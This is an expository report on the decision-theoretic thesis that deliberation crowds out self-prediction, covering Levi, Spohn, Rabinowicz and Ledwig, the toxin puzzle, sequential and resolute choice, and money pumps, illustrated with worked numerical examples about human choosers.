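# Deliberation, self-prediction and the choices one will face later

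## What the thesis forbids and what it leaves open

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. One disputed claim in the field is that, while deciding what to do, an agent should not predict which option it will take. The American philosopher Isaac Levi gave this claim its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction", and this report calls it the crowding-out thesis. The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had defended a closely related claim since the 1970s under the name "no probabilities for acts".

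Ines, a nurse in Ghent, has until Friday to accept a job offer from a hospital in Lyon, accept one from a hospital in Turin, or stay where she is. On Monday, before she has started to think it through, a friend asks what she will do. Ines knows herself fairly well and puts the chance that she will choose Lyon at 80 per cent. On Friday she sits down with the letters and decides. According to the crowding-out thesis, while she is choosing between Lyon, Turin and Ghent, she should not also be estimating how likely she is to pick Lyon. The thesis allows Monday's forecast, which may be a very good one.

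### Options, credences and bets

In this debate, to deliberate is to weigh what one might do in order to decide what to do. Deliberation need not be slow or even conscious. An option is an act that the agent takes to be open to it in its current decision. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, adds that the agent must have complete control over the act, though only relative to the model that describes the decision. For example, a simple model of walking across town leaves out everything that could go wrong and treats the walk as one act. A model that includes every step cannot treat it that way, because the agent may then doubt that it will arrive. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, makes a similar demand, that the agent must fully believe it will carry out whatever it chooses. So if the hospital in Lyon might still withdraw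 its offer, Ines's options on Friday include sending the acceptance but not moving to Lyon.

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability, and decision theorists often measure it by bets. Suppose a bet costs 90 euros and pays 200 if a certain event happens. (The figures come from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's 2002 paper *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*) If an agent is equally willing to buy or sell this bet, the bet is fair for that agent, and the agent's betting rate for the event is the price divided by the prize, 90/200 or 0.45. If the agent cares only about the expected payoff, its credence in the event must also be 0.45, since a 0.45 chance of gaining 110 euros balances a 0.55 chance of losing 90. Spohn and Levi have both used this link between credence and betting rate to argue for the thesis.

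### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the crowding-out thesis. According to the weak thesis, an agent who is choosing gives none of the options a probability of one or zero. According to the strong thesis, the agent gives them no probabilities at all. If Ines kept her 80 per cent probability for Lyon while choosing on Friday, she would violate the strong thesis but not the weak one. If she were already certain of Lyon while still choosing, she would violate both. Many have held some version of the weak thesis, including the economist G. L. S. Shackle and the philosophers Alvin Goldman and Richard Jeffrey. Spohn and Levi are the foremost defenders of the strong thesis.

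Levi accepted the division but objected that the weak thesis, as Rabinowicz words it, is false. Part of his objection is what he himself calls a quibble. While Ines deliberates, she is certain that she will take exactly one of her three options. This is a prediction about her own choice, and she gives it probability one even as she deliberates. But Rabinowicz's wording concerns the options one at a time, so it is doubtful whether the quibble applies to it.

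The rest of the objection is stronger. Levi holds that an agent can give something probability zero without ruling it out. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads settles at one half with probability one, but a sequence that never settles there is still possible. Similarly, an agent free to stop a pointer anywhere on a dial might give each point probability zero without ruling any of them out. Levi's weak thesis therefore does not use probabilities. It requires that every option remain a serious possibility, meaning that nothing the agent fully believes rules it out. Rabinowicz's version implies Levi's, but an agent who gives each point on the dial probability zero can satisfy Levi's and still violate Rabinowicz's. The difference hardly matters in a choice between three job offers.

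Levi restates the strong thesis in the same framework. Three options form eight sets, counting the empty set and the full set. Each set stands for a prediction. For example, the set containing Lyon and Turin stands for the prediction that Ines will leave Ghent. Levi gives the full set probability one and the empty set probability zero, and assigns no number to the other six. So on Friday Ines should not assign a probability to leaving Ghent, any more than to choosing Lyon.

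Nor can she put a number on things that depend on her choice. Let A be the choice of Lyon, and let E be a visit from her sister next summer, which Ines thinks 90 per cent likely if she chooses Lyon and 40 per cent likely if she does not. The probability calculus gives

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)].

If Ines also says the visit is 80 per cent likely, then P(A) = (0.8 − 0.4)/(0.9 − 0.4) = 0.8, and she has a probability for Lyon after all. Spohn drew this consequence in 1977. Under the strong thesis, she can keep the two conditional probabilities, 90 and 40 per cent, which she needs to compare Lyon with the alternatives, but she cannot have an overall probability for the visit.

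In Levi's view, an agent can assign probabilities to its own options, but it should not use them as it uses other credences, to work out what those options are worth. He does not hold that having these probabilities makes the agent incoherent, only that they serve no purpose without that use. Rabinowicz describes a milder reading of both theses, on which a person can switch between deliberating and predicting. If somebody interrupts Ines on Friday and asks what she is going to do, she can report her 80 per cent, but she has to set it aside when she returns to choosing.

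### Which choice the thesis covers

Levi and Spohn both limit the thesis to the choice an agent is now making. Levi did so in a 1991 essay on sequential choice, where one choice follows another. In the passage that Rabinowicz quotes, an agent at stage 1 "does not regard his options at stage 2 as available" and might very well assign probabilities to what it will choose there. On Levi's account, an agent can predict its own choices at other times in the same way that it predicts other people's choices.

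In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Spohn restricts the principle to actions "presently at issue". An agent can still predict its later decision situations, meaning the options, beliefs and desires it will have when a given choice comes up, and from these predict what it will do. When the later choice comes up, the principle applies to that choice too.

The choice at issue is the one the agent is trying to settle by its present deliberation. A later choice is one the agent expects to face but is not settling now. Spohn did not at first distinguish the two so clearly. His book *Grundlagen der Entscheidungstheorie* (1978) applies the principle to acts still open to the person deciding, which excludes past acts and the acts of others. It postpones the question of how the principle fits with the forecasts people plainly make about their own future acts. Rabinowicz reports that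 by 1999 Spohn allowed probabilities for future actions and denied them only for present ones.

The case is more complicated when the later choice depends on the present one. Suppose that Ines's landlord asks her on Monday whether she will renew her lease in Ghent, so that she has a choice to make then too. She thinks that she will choose Lyon with probability 0.6 if she renews and 0.85 if she does not. The strong thesis permits these conditional forecasts, which are probabilities for a later choice on the supposition that she takes a particular present option. But she cannot also keep her unconditional 80 per cent. If E is choosing Lyon and A is renewing the lease, the formula above gives (0.8 − 0.85)/(0.6 − 0.85) = 0.2 as her probability for renewing, which the thesis forbids because renewing is one of the options she is choosing between. While she considers the lease, she can have only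 the two conditional forecasts.

### When the act happens and when the choice happens

The words "present" and "future" can mislead here, because people may choose an act long before they perform it. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, points out that people often go to bed with a plan and simply carry it out the next morning, and that they decide on a holiday many months ahead. His formal model therefore allows any interval between a decision and the act it settles, and it lets one decision fix a whole course of acts.

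Someone deciding today whether to spend next summer in Portugal is already deliberating about what she will do next summer. Under the strong thesis, she should assign no probability to choosing Portugal while she deliberates, even though she won't leave for eight months. By contrast, someone answering a rapid series of questions on a screen may not yet be choosing her second answer while she chooses her first, even if the second follows half a second later. In that case, she is free to predict her second answer.

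Spohn argues that, from her own point of view, the traveller cannot decide on Portugal today while expecting to decide again in June, because she would be admitting that she had not really decided today. An outsider may still count two decisions about one act, as when a woman sincerely promises to marry and two weeks later just as sincerely refuses. If the traveller is only leaning towards Portugal and means to choose in June, the choice is a later one and she can forecast it. Similarly, Ines's 80 per cent was a forecast because she had left the matter for Friday. If she had begun to settle it on Monday, the thesis would have applied then.

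Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, distinguishes acts that the agent can perform now from acts that it will be able to perform only later, and argues that the principle concerns the former. Read literally, this would exclude the holiday from the thesis even for someone choosing it today, so the time of the choice is a better test in such cases than the time of the act.

Frederic Schick, by contrast, extends the weak thesis to all the options an agent expects to confront. According to Rabinowicz, his reason is that an agent can agonise over a future act beforehand and so already have it as an option. This is true of a future act the agent is trying to settle now, and Spohn's clause covers such acts. It is less clear how the argument applies to a choice left for later.

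A person can doubt whether she will carry out what she chooses. The traveller, for example, may wonder whether she will be well enough to go in July. Rabinowicz notes that defenders of the strong thesis accept this, since they treat only the choice as unpredictable, not its implementation. But if she has this doubt, the control condition implies that her option today is to book or plan the trip, not to take it.

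### The thesis as a ban on self-knowledge

Without its scope clause, the thesis becomes the much bolder claim that agents cannot know in advance what they will do. Its short names make this reading easy. "No probabilities for acts" refers to neither a time nor a choice, and a reader of the 1978 book can easily take "still open" to mean "future". Ledwig reads the book this way in *The Rationality of Probabilities for Actions in Decision Theory*.

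Spohn accepts that people can predict their own actions. He says the main objection to the principle has always rested on taking it to deny this. Objectors point out that other people predict a person's actions all the time, and that she knows herself much better than they do. The thesis also lets a person use some of these predictions in her decisions, though a subtler misreading takes it to rule them all out. When Ines decides on Monday whether to renew her lease, she can use what she expects to do on Friday, but not a probability that she will renew.

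A general ban on self-prediction would make planning impossible, because the value of a first step often depends on what one will do at a later one. Rabinowicz shows this with a game for two players, X and Y. X moves first and can go down or up. If X goes down, the game ends and both players get 9. If X goes up, Y can go down, which ends the game with 0 for both, or up, which gives X a second move. X can then go down, which gives both players 0, or up, which gives both 10.

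The best course is for X to go up, then Y, then X again. To start on it, X has to expect that Y will go up and that he himself will go up at the end. Suppose he is sure of Y, and let p be his credence that he will make the right last move. Going up at the start is then worth 10p to him, which beats the safe 9 only if p is greater than 0.9. If the thesis forbade X to have any value for p, he could not compare the two first moves. The actual thesis allows him a value for p at the start, because the last move is still a later choice. When he reaches the last move and is choosing between 10 and 0, the strong thesis no longer allows him one.

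## Forecasting whether you will wear shorts next winter

At his first move, X can use a probability for what he will do at his last move, but he has to set it aside once he gets there. Spohn's own example of such a change, from 1977, is about whether one will wear shorts next winter.

### A probability with no work to do

Spohn stated his principle as a rule for decision models, which are formal descriptions of an agent's choice. He holds that an adequate model contains no subjective probabilities for the agent's acts, explicitly or implicitly, except trivial conditional ones, such as the probability of an act given that same act, which is one. The rule counts against Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), in which acts are propositions and have probabilities like any other proposition.

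His main argument is that such probabilities play no part in finding the best act. Suppose someone offers Karl, who lives in Munich, 1,000 marks to go out in shorts on a cold January day. Karl would pay 200 marks to avoid the embarrassment and 400 to avoid catching a cold. He thinks a cold 30 per cent likely if he wears shorts and 10 per cent likely if he wears trousers. Then

value of shorts = 1,000 − 200 − 0.3 × 400 = 680

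value of trousers = −0.1 × 400 = −40.

Both sums contain the probability of a cold given an act, but neither contains the probability of the act itself. Karl might think himself 5 per cent likely to take the money, or 95 per cent, and shorts would still win by 720 marks. Nobody could tell from his choices or preferences which of these numbers he had. Spohn wants a decision model to capture the beliefs and desires that show up in choices and preferences, so he sees no sense in ascribing either number to Karl. (He also has an argument from betting, that a person's readiness to bet on his own act depends on what he would gain and not on the odds.)

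In his later talk on free will, Spohn says that parsimony was always his main point. He has never seen a decision rule that ranks acts by how probable they are. Even Jeffrey's theory ranks them by the probabilities of other things given the acts.

This argument applies only to the acts that Karl is comparing. It doesn't rule out using forecasts of his other acts, which sometimes belong in the calculation. If a shop sells off its summer stock in October, whether Karl should buy a pair of shorts depends partly on how likely he is to wear them before spring. That probability enters his calculation just as the probability of a cold did in January.

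### What the October forecast is about

Suppose Karl says in October that he will very probably not wear shorts outdoors next winter. Spohn takes this to mean that Karl thinks he is very unlikely to get into a situation where shorts would be best, such as the temperature passing 20 degrees, someone offering him 1,000 marks, or fashion suddenly demanding shorts. On Spohn's view, the remark does not express a genuine probability for an act. He adds that people make such remarks only about acts they do not yet have to decide on. Once Karl has to decide whether to wear his shorts, the remark is "out of place".

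The crowding-out thesis needs only the point about timing. The paraphrase is a further claim, and it is easier to judge with the probability calculus written out. If s stands for the various situations Karl might be in, then

P(shorts) = sum over all s of P(s) × P(shorts | s).

Spohn's paraphrase amounts to setting P(shorts | s) to one in situations where shorts would be best and to zero in all others. The sum then reduces to the probability of getting into a situation where shorts are best. This assumes that Karl can and will do whatever is best.

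Ledwig attacks the assumption about ability. She thinks it unlikely that she will run 100 metres in 9 seconds next year. Spohn's paraphrase would turn this into the belief that she is unlikely to get into a situation where doing so would be best. But competing in the Olympic Games would be such a situation, and she still couldn't run that fast. So the situation might be likely while the run remained very unlikely.

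Ledwig returns to the example in her 2005 paper, which van der Hoek (2006) reprinted in *Uncertainty, Rationality, and Agency*. In this version, the time is 7 seconds. She considers the reply that a strong-willed person who knows she always does what she thinks best could accept the paraphrase, and answers that not everyone is like that.

I think the running example does less damage than the point about strength of will.

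A runner cannot simply choose to finish in 9 seconds, so under Spohn's control condition her option is to run as fast as she can, and finishing in 9 seconds is an outcome that can have a probability like any other. Wearing shorts, however, is within Karl's power. If he sometimes fails to do what he thinks best, the probability that he wears them in a given decision situation, P(shorts | s), still lies between zero and one. Suppose he gives a 2 per cent chance to a situation where shorts are best, in which he would wear them with probability 0.9, and that he would otherwise wear them with probability 0.01. His forecast is then 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 2.8 per cent, whereas the paraphrase gives 2 per cent, the chance that shorts will be best. This fits Ledwig's proposal that people assign probabilities to acts conditional on a decision situation.

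She also objects that Spohn assumes full control without arguing for it. The assumption simplifies the models, but she thinks an idealisation is acceptable only if it loses no relevant information. As examples of limited control, she cites the many people who try every day to lose weight and a marksman who may miss a moving target 100 metres away even when the light and his concentration are perfect.

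Spohn can treat the marksman and the dieter as he treats the runner, by saying that the marksman's option is to fire and the dieter's is to refuse this particular dessert. The complaint then changes what counts as an option but doesn't show that options need probabilities. It would be more serious if people had full control over nothing, because the principle would then never apply. But Spohn requires less than full control in *Grundlagen der Entscheidungstheorie*. The acts in a model are whichever of its variables come closest to being under the agent's control, and only someone who insists on complete control has to look for more basic acts inside the body.

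### What Spohn allowed in 1978

Ledwig takes the shorts passage as evidence that the principle covers acts a person can perform now, because Spohn grants there that people have beliefs about what they will wear next winter and objects only once they face the choice. But if Karl may forecast what he will wear in January, she does not see why Spohn paraphrases his forecast as one about something else. Levi had suspected that Spohn meant to deny that agents can predict even their later acts. Ledwig concludes that the paraphrase, taken strictly, does imply that they cannot.

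Early in *Grundlagen der Entscheidungstheorie* (1978), Spohn raises two apparent counterexamples to his principle: a forecast about whether he will wear shorts next winter, and a game of correspondence chess. In the chess example, a visitor finds him pondering his next move, and he says that he will probably castle queenside. If the visitor keeps asking whether he really believes this, he will eventually snap that the question is whether he wants to.

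More than a hundred pages later, Spohn returns to the question he had postponed and writes that the principle is not meant to forbid probabilities for one's own future acts. Such a ban, he says, would be wrong-headed. People have opinions about what others will do, and someone with a theory of human behaviour will usually apply it to himself too. Karl can forecast that he won't wear shorts next winter without any theory. His only reason may be that he has never worn them in winter before. His forecast is a belief about the act itself, so by 1978 Spohn no longer needed the paraphrase.

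Rabinowicz writes that the 1978 book "seems to entertain" extending the strong thesis to future acts, and that Spohn later changed his mind. *Strategic Rationality* (1999) does not support this, since Spohn says there that he had granted from the beginning that people can have beliefs about future behaviour they are not now deliberating about. His wording is easy to misread, though, because the same passage describes Jeffrey's mistake as giving the agent probabilities for "her own future actions", when Spohn means the acts that the agent has to decide on.

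Spohn's formal models may also have encouraged the wider reading. If Karl settles a whole course of acts at once, the model assigns no probability to any of them, even those months away. In 1999 Spohn called this way of choosing naive unless something forces the agent to fix the whole course now. Karl has to choose only the first act immediately, and by the time he faces the later ones he may know more or want different things.

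Schick extends only the weak thesis to later choices. His view allows Karl to think it 97 per cent likely that he will leave his shorts in the drawer next January, but not to be certain of it if he expects to have the choice. Rabinowicz objects that players could then no longer work backwards from their last move to their first. But in Rabinowicz's own game, X needs only a credence above 0.9 in his last move, and the weak thesis would allow 0.95. The extension would cause trouble where a plan is worth following only if the agent is certain of a later choice, or where many small doubts add up along a long chain of choices.

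### Forecasting the situation that will cause the act

Spohn says that Karl forecasts a later act by predicting the decision situation he will face and working out what would be best in it. Spohn pointed out in 1999 that this method gives no probability for an act the agent has to choose now. After deliberating, the agent can assign probability one to the best option and zero to the others, but those probabilities only record the result of the deliberation.

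By 2012 Spohn had turned this idea into what he calls reflexive decision models. His ordinary models are graphs with nodes for acts and events, and arrows from causes to effects. A reflexive model also has decision nodes. Each stands for a whole decision situation together with the intention it leads to, and has an arrow to the act it causes.

He illustrates these models with the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers Karl 10,000 dollars if, by midnight tonight, he intends to drink a glass of toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make him feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner detects whether he has the intention, and the scientist pays based only on its reading, so Karl doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money.

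Suppose the sickness is as bad for Karl as losing 1,000 dollars. At noon the reading is already fixed, and drinking would leave him worse off by the equivalent of 1,000 dollars whatever the reading was. He can see this tonight, so it seems he cannot honestly form the intention to drink.

In one of Spohn's two reflexive models of the story, the decision node is at noon, after the scan. That choice is still in the future tonight, so Karl can forecast it. He expects to have no reason to drink at noon, so he gives drinking a probability close to zero.

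The other model has its decision node before midnight, with one arrow to the scanner's reading and another to the drinking. If the scanner is reliable and Karl does what he decides, deciding to drink is worth 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000 dollars and deciding not to is worth nothing. Karl is choosing tonight whether to drink tomorrow, so under Spohn's principle he can't assign a probability to drinking until he has decided. After that he can be nearly certain that he will drink, and at noon he has nothing left to choose. The glass and the hour are the same in both models, but Karl can forecast his drinking as a later choice only in the first.

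Karl gets the money only if he can decide tonight in the required sense. Spohn's requirement is strict, since Karl has to intend to keep to his decision, refuse to reconsider it, and not even think that he might. The model ensures this by having no decision node at noon. If Karl knows that he will think again when he sees the glass, the model with the late node describes him better, and he will not get the money. Spohn had already noted in 1999 that critics find this kind of resolve unbelievable because only an act of will seems to sustain it, and drawing the graph does not answer their objection.

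### What happens to the forecast in January

Suppose it reaches 21 degrees in Munich one day in January, and shorts would be best by Karl's own standards. His forecast that he will wear them rises from 2.8 to 90 per cent. So far he has only learned about the weather, and any forecaster would have made the same change. What happens to the 90 per cent forecast when he opens the wardrobe and starts to choose?

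As Rabinowicz understands Levi, Karl has to give up his estimate when he starts to deliberate. Levi's term for giving up a belief is "contract". Rabinowicz finds this requirement hard to explain, because Karl's evidence about himself is as good as it was before and he remembers how he reached his estimate. He has learned nothing from starting to deliberate that counts against it.

The milder reading of the thesis avoids this loss. Rabinowicz describes it as a mind with separate modules, one for estimating probabilities and one for choosing. The first keeps the 90 per cent estimate, and the second does not use it. The philosopher Howard Sobel told him that this is just common sense in fashionable terms. Nobody would say that Karl had only just formed the opinion he reports when interrupted, "except for the sake of maintaining an argument". This is a good reason to doubt that the estimate has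 disappeared, but a weaker objection to Levi's 2007 position, which denies only that such probabilities have a use in choosing.

Spohn had worked out a version of this division in *Grundlagen der Entscheidungstheorie*, using the example of a man who might visit an open-air pool on 17 July 1990. The man has opinions about that day's weather and about whether he will go. Someone then freezes him and thaws him at one o'clock that day. His opinions are intact, he has no news of the weather, and he has to choose whether to go.

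Spohn gives no figures, but suppose that before the man was frozen, he thought the probability of fine weather at noon was 0.6. He thought he would go with probability 0.5 if it was fine and 0.05 if it was not. His probability of going was therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32. He also took going as a sign of fine weather, since the probability of fine weather given that he went was 0.3/0.32, or about 0.94, compared with 0.6 overall.

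When the man chooses, Spohn lets him use the 60 per cent and the probabilities of what might follow from going or staying. The man sets aside the 0.5 and the 0.05, along with the forecast of 0.32 that depends on them. He should not think that going to the pool at two can improve the weather at noon. In choosing, he treats his act as a cause of other things and never as an effect of them. He loses nothing by doing this, because the numbers he uses and the numbers he sets aside together determine his original opinions.

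Spohn admits that the two sets of opinions can come to disagree. If the man later learns only that he went, his original opinions give a 94 per cent probability of fine weather at noon, while the opinions he used in choosing still give 60 per cent. In this odd case 60 per cent seems right, because he chose without having seen the sky. Spohn offers no general rule for reconciling the two sets.

On Spohn's account, the forecast does no harm, and Karl's choice needs no protection from it, because the calculation that ranks his options doesn't use it. When Karl finds that shorts are best, he can easily predict that he will wear them, but this prediction follows from his decision and contributes nothing to it.

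Rabinowicz replies that an agent doesn't have to give up a probability just because it is useless. Karl's forecast was useful in October, and if it does no harm in January, he has no reason to give it up. This counts against Levi if Levi requires Karl to do so. It has less force against Spohn, who leaves the forecast out of the model of the choice but lets Karl keep it.

Rabinowicz also thinks that the number could be useful during deliberation. Levi holds that people do not deliberate about options they are certain they will not take. Rabinowicz extends this to options that are only unlikely, so Karl can save time by giving little thought to an option that looks unattractive at first and that he is unlikely to choose. Rabinowicz also suggests that credences and inclinations might affect each other as deliberation goes on. Spohn replied to him privately that this mistakes decision theory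 for a theory of how people deliberate, and that no adequate theory of that process exists.

A defender of the strong thesis can accept much of the point about saving time. Suppose that on an ordinary cold morning Karl first decides which clothes to consider and then picks among them. When he makes the first choice, the second is still in the future, so he can use conditional forecasts of it. He might think that he would pick the shorts with probability 0.01 if he considered them and zero if he did not. If picking them would make him 50 marks better off, considering them is worth half a mark, which may be too little to justify the effort. He can work this out without a probability that he will consider the shorts, and so without an overall probability that he will wear them. But if Karl keeps adjusting how much thought he gives each garment while he is already weighing them against each other,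 he has no separate earlier choice in which to use the forecast, and Rabinowicz's proposal does conflict with the strong thesis.

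## Choosing now in the light of a later choice: a phone call that may go badly

Whether Karl should consider his shorts depended on what he expected to pick afterwards. More serious choices can have the same form. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, the philosopher Stephen White imagines a woman who would like to phone her mother on Mother's Day. A kind call would be the best thing she could do. But their conversations usually go badly, and she has good reason to expect that she will say something cruel once they are talking. Nothing would force her to, and she would be to blame if she did. White thinks she arguably should not call, and suggests an email instead.

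### What the forecast does

Call her Clara. White gives no figures, but suppose that a kind call is worth 10, a cruel call −20, and an email with no call 0. If Clara thinks she would be kind with probability 0.3, then

value of calling = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−20) = −11,

and she should send the email. If p is the probability that she would be kind, calling is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20. This is above zero only if p is greater than two thirds.

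Clara can't compare her two options without some idea of p. If she refused to forecast her own behaviour, she could say only that calling is worth between −20 and 10, which is too wide a range to decide whether to call. But p is the probability of kindness given a call, so she can estimate it without assigning a probability to calling. She has to avoid assigning an overall probability to hurting her mother today, because that would be 0.7 times the probability that she calls.

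The forecast also passes Spohn's test for probabilities in decision models, which was whether they show up in choices and preferences. Clara calls if p is 0.8, which makes calling worth 4, and writes the email if p is 0.3. Anyone who knows what the outcomes are worth to her can tell from her choice whether her forecast is above or below two thirds.

White agrees with Spohn that a probability for a present option has no such use. He adds that such a probability can undermine itself: if you get up because you think you will probably stay in bed, your reason for getting up is gone. Clara's forecast doesn't have this problem, because deciding on the email doesn't change how she would have behaved on the phone.

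She may also have better options than these two. White uses the term "agency-supporting acts" for steps that make it easier to do what one should, such as arranging support from other people. If Clara's husband sat next to her during the call, she might be kind with probability 0.8. Even if embarrassment at his presence lowered the value of the call by 1, calling would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3, which is more than the email is worth. To find this option, she needs a separate forecast for each way of making the call.

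### Trees and plans

Levi described choices of this kind in *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, the 1991 essay in which he limited the thesis to present options. His agent chooses between A and B at stage 1. Option A leads to a choice between options 1 and 2, and option B to a choice between 3 and 4. A diagram of this problem branches like a tree, so decision theorists call this representation the tree form, or extensive form. In Clara's tree, emailing leads to no further choice, and calling leads to a second choice between kindness and cruelty.

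In the plan form, or normal form, the agent chooses among all complete plans at the start. Clara has three plans: send the email, call and be kind, or call and be cruel. "Call and be kind" is a present option worth 10, so she should call. In the tree form of the same decision, her only present options are to call or to send the email. Calling is worth −11, so she should send the email.

The US National Science Foundation (1987), summarising a project by Levi, reported that scholars of game and decision theory seemed to agree that the two forms are equivalent for judging plans. The economist Peter Hammond relied on this equivalence in an influential 1988 paper. He started from the idea that only the consequences of acts matter. Clara's tree and her list of plans can lead to the same three outcomes, so on his principle an outcome that is acceptable in one should be acceptable in the other.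 Hammond hoped to use this idea to settle disputes about the principles of rational choice, including the principles behind maximising expected utility.

Levi objected that the plan form assumes too much about what an agent can do at the start. In *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (2002), quoted in Rabinowicz's *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, he argues that an agent at the first choice "has no control then over what he will choose later" and can only predict it. Clara can decide at noon to dial, but she can't yet make the choice she will face ten minutes later, when her mother asks about her love life. Being kind becomes an option only then, so there is no time at which she can choose both to call and to be kind.

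This is why Levi lets an agent treat her later choices like the choices of other people. Suppose Clara only dials, and her brother, who is 30 per cent likely to be kind, does the talking. Calling is again worth −11. Nobody would say that Clara has the option "call and have him be kind", worth 10. Levi sees no more reason to say that she has the option "call and be kind" when she will do the talking herself.

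### Sophisticated and resolute choice

An agent makes a sophisticated choice when she works out what she will in fact choose later, and then chooses the best first step given that. The economist Robert Strotz described such an agent as choosing "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow". Clara does this when she compares the email with the call she expects to have.

The need to take a later choice into account doesn't always come from weakness of will. *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (Siniscalchi 2010) describes an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are amber and the other 60 are blue or green in unknown proportions. A player chooses between two tickets on a ball drawn from the urn. Both pay 1 if the ball is green. If it isn't, the safe ticket pays a half. With the other ticket, the player learns that the ball isn't green and then bets on amber or blue for a prize of 1.

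This player dislikes unknown odds and judges each option by the lowest average payoff that the unknown mix allows. At the start, the second ticket with a plan to bet on blue looks best. It wins on blue or green, which guarantees her 60/90, or two thirds. The safe ticket guarantees a half, and the second ticket with a plan to bet on amber guarantees only a third. But once she learns that the ball is not green, she will prefer amber, because there may be no blue balls, whereas the chance of amber is at least a third. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and takes the safe ticket, even though the plan to bet on blue is worth two thirds at the start.

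Strotz wrote that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals", which goes further than Levi's comparison with other people. Siniscalchi shows that sophistication doesn't require dividing a person in this way, because it can appear in one person's preferences between whole decision trees. At the start, his player would like to commit herself to betting on blue, but she places no value on merely having blue available later, since she expects to bet on amber.

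A resolute chooser, by contrast, carries out a plan she has adopted, even if she would otherwise prefer something else when the time comes. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this way of choosing in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). If Clara is resolute and knows it, she can decide at noon both to call and to be kind. The plan is then a present option worth 10. Her tone on the phone is now part of what she is choosing, so under the strong thesis she should not forecast it while she deliberates. She is like Karl in the version of the toxin puzzle where he decides before midnight and leaves himself nothing to choose at noon.

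Resolving to be kind is not enough, though, if Clara doubts that the resolution will last, because her tone is then still a later choice. If the resolution raised her chance of kindness from 0.3 to 0.5, calling would be worth −5, and she should still send the email.

### Trusting oneself at the later choice

Sophisticated choosers often predict their later choices by backward induction. As Rabinowicz describes it, the agent starts with the last choice on each branch of the decision tree and finds the best move there. She predicts that she would make that move, uses the prediction to find the best move one step earlier, and repeats this back to the start. Each prediction relies on her belief that she will choose rationally when she gets there. Without that belief, she could not infer what she will do from what would be best.

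Clara lacks this belief. By the values she holds at noon, being kind is the best thing to do once she is on the phone. If she trusted herself to be kind, she would set p to one and call. If she instead expects her preferences to change as soon as her mother provokes her, and works backwards from those later preferences, she predicts cruelty for certain and calling is worth −20. Her forecast of 0.3 comes from how earlier calls have gone. She can use it to make a sophisticated choice, but she can't derive it by assuming that she will do what is best.

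The procedure can also lead people with cyclic preferences to lose money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A. He owns C and has 100 dollars. A trader offers him B for C, then A for B, then C for A, and charges a dollar each time. If Alex accepts every offer, he gets his old computer back and has 97 dollars left.

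Foresight helps him if one refusal ends the trading. He can see that he would accept the third offer, so he would refuse the second and keep B. He therefore accepts the first offer and stops with B and 99 dollars, which he prefers to what he had at the start.

Rabinowicz found a version in which foresight doesn't help. The trader comes three times whatever Alex does, and repeats any offer that Alex refused on the previous visit. On the last visit, Alex would accept whichever trade was offered. Working backwards, he finds that he should accept on the second visit too. So if he refused the first offer, he would accept the next two and end with A and 98 dollars. If he accepts the first offer, he ends with C and 97 dollars. He prefers the second outcome, so he accepts all three offers, knowing what he will end up with.

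Refusing all three offers would have left Alex with C and 100 dollars. In the plan form this is one of his options, so he seems to have chosen something plainly worse than he could have had. Levi disagrees, because on the first visit Alex can refuse only the first offer, and he expects to accept the others. On Levi's view, Alex never chooses an option when a better one is open to him. Levi compares the loss to a tax on preferences like Alex's, and he doesn't think that paying it makes Alex irrational.

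Rabinowicz replied by changing the case. Suppose that Alex could decide on all three visits at once and keep to his decision, but takes the offers one by one instead. He could then refuse every offer, even though he never considers doing so. So some people who lose money this way had a better option all along. The reply doesn't cover an Alex who cannot settle his later answers in advance, and Levi's defence still works for him. The plan form is right for someone who can settle the whole plan now, which Clara cannot do.

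To use backward induction, an agent also has to predict that she would choose rationally even at points she could reach only by choosing irrationally, where she would have reason to doubt her own rationality. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, call this assumption implausible. They turn to problems that avoid this worry because backward induction always recommends a move that ends the sequence. Clara's forecast doesn't depend on the assumption, since it allows for her choosing badly.

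### Whether the forecast evades responsibility

The comparison with Clara's brother may seem to excuse her too easily, because she decides what she says on the phone but not what he says. If she can be kind, it seems that she should call and be kind.

The philosopher Berislav Marušić develops this objection in *Evidence and Agency* (2015). He thinks that when something is up to a person, she should settle whether she will do it by looking at the reasons for and against doing it. If she looks at the evidence about what she will do instead, she evades the decision and treats the matter as if it were not up to her. On this view, Clara asks how likely she is to be kind when she should be deciding to be kind.

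Schwenkler and Bierson explain in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges* that Marušić does allow people to take some account of their weaknesses. Someone considering giving up coffee may take into account how unpleasant it would be and how much willpower it would take, but not the chance that he would fail. A gambler who has decided to stop may stay away from casinos because he would probably give in if he went. This prediction helps him carry out a decision he has already made.

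Schwenkler and Bierson think Marušić must still condemn Clara's email, at least if her worry is that she will stop trying to be polite. (If she might be cruel however hard she tried, kindness would not be wholly up to her, and the objection would not apply.) But the gambler's defence seems open to Clara too. If she has decided not to hurt her mother, staying off the phone is a way to carry out that decision. Her reasoning looks evasive only if we take her to be deciding whether to make a kind call. Marušić would need to explain why we should describe her case that way but not the gambler's.

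White answers that when Clara forecasts cruelty, she concludes that she can't settle the matter at noon, because she would probably abandon any resolution she made. She can accept this and still hold that she will settle it on the phone and be responsible for what she says. White agrees that something is wrong with a person who can't count on her own resolutions, but he thinks she has to deal with this problem, and ignoring the evidence would not solve it.

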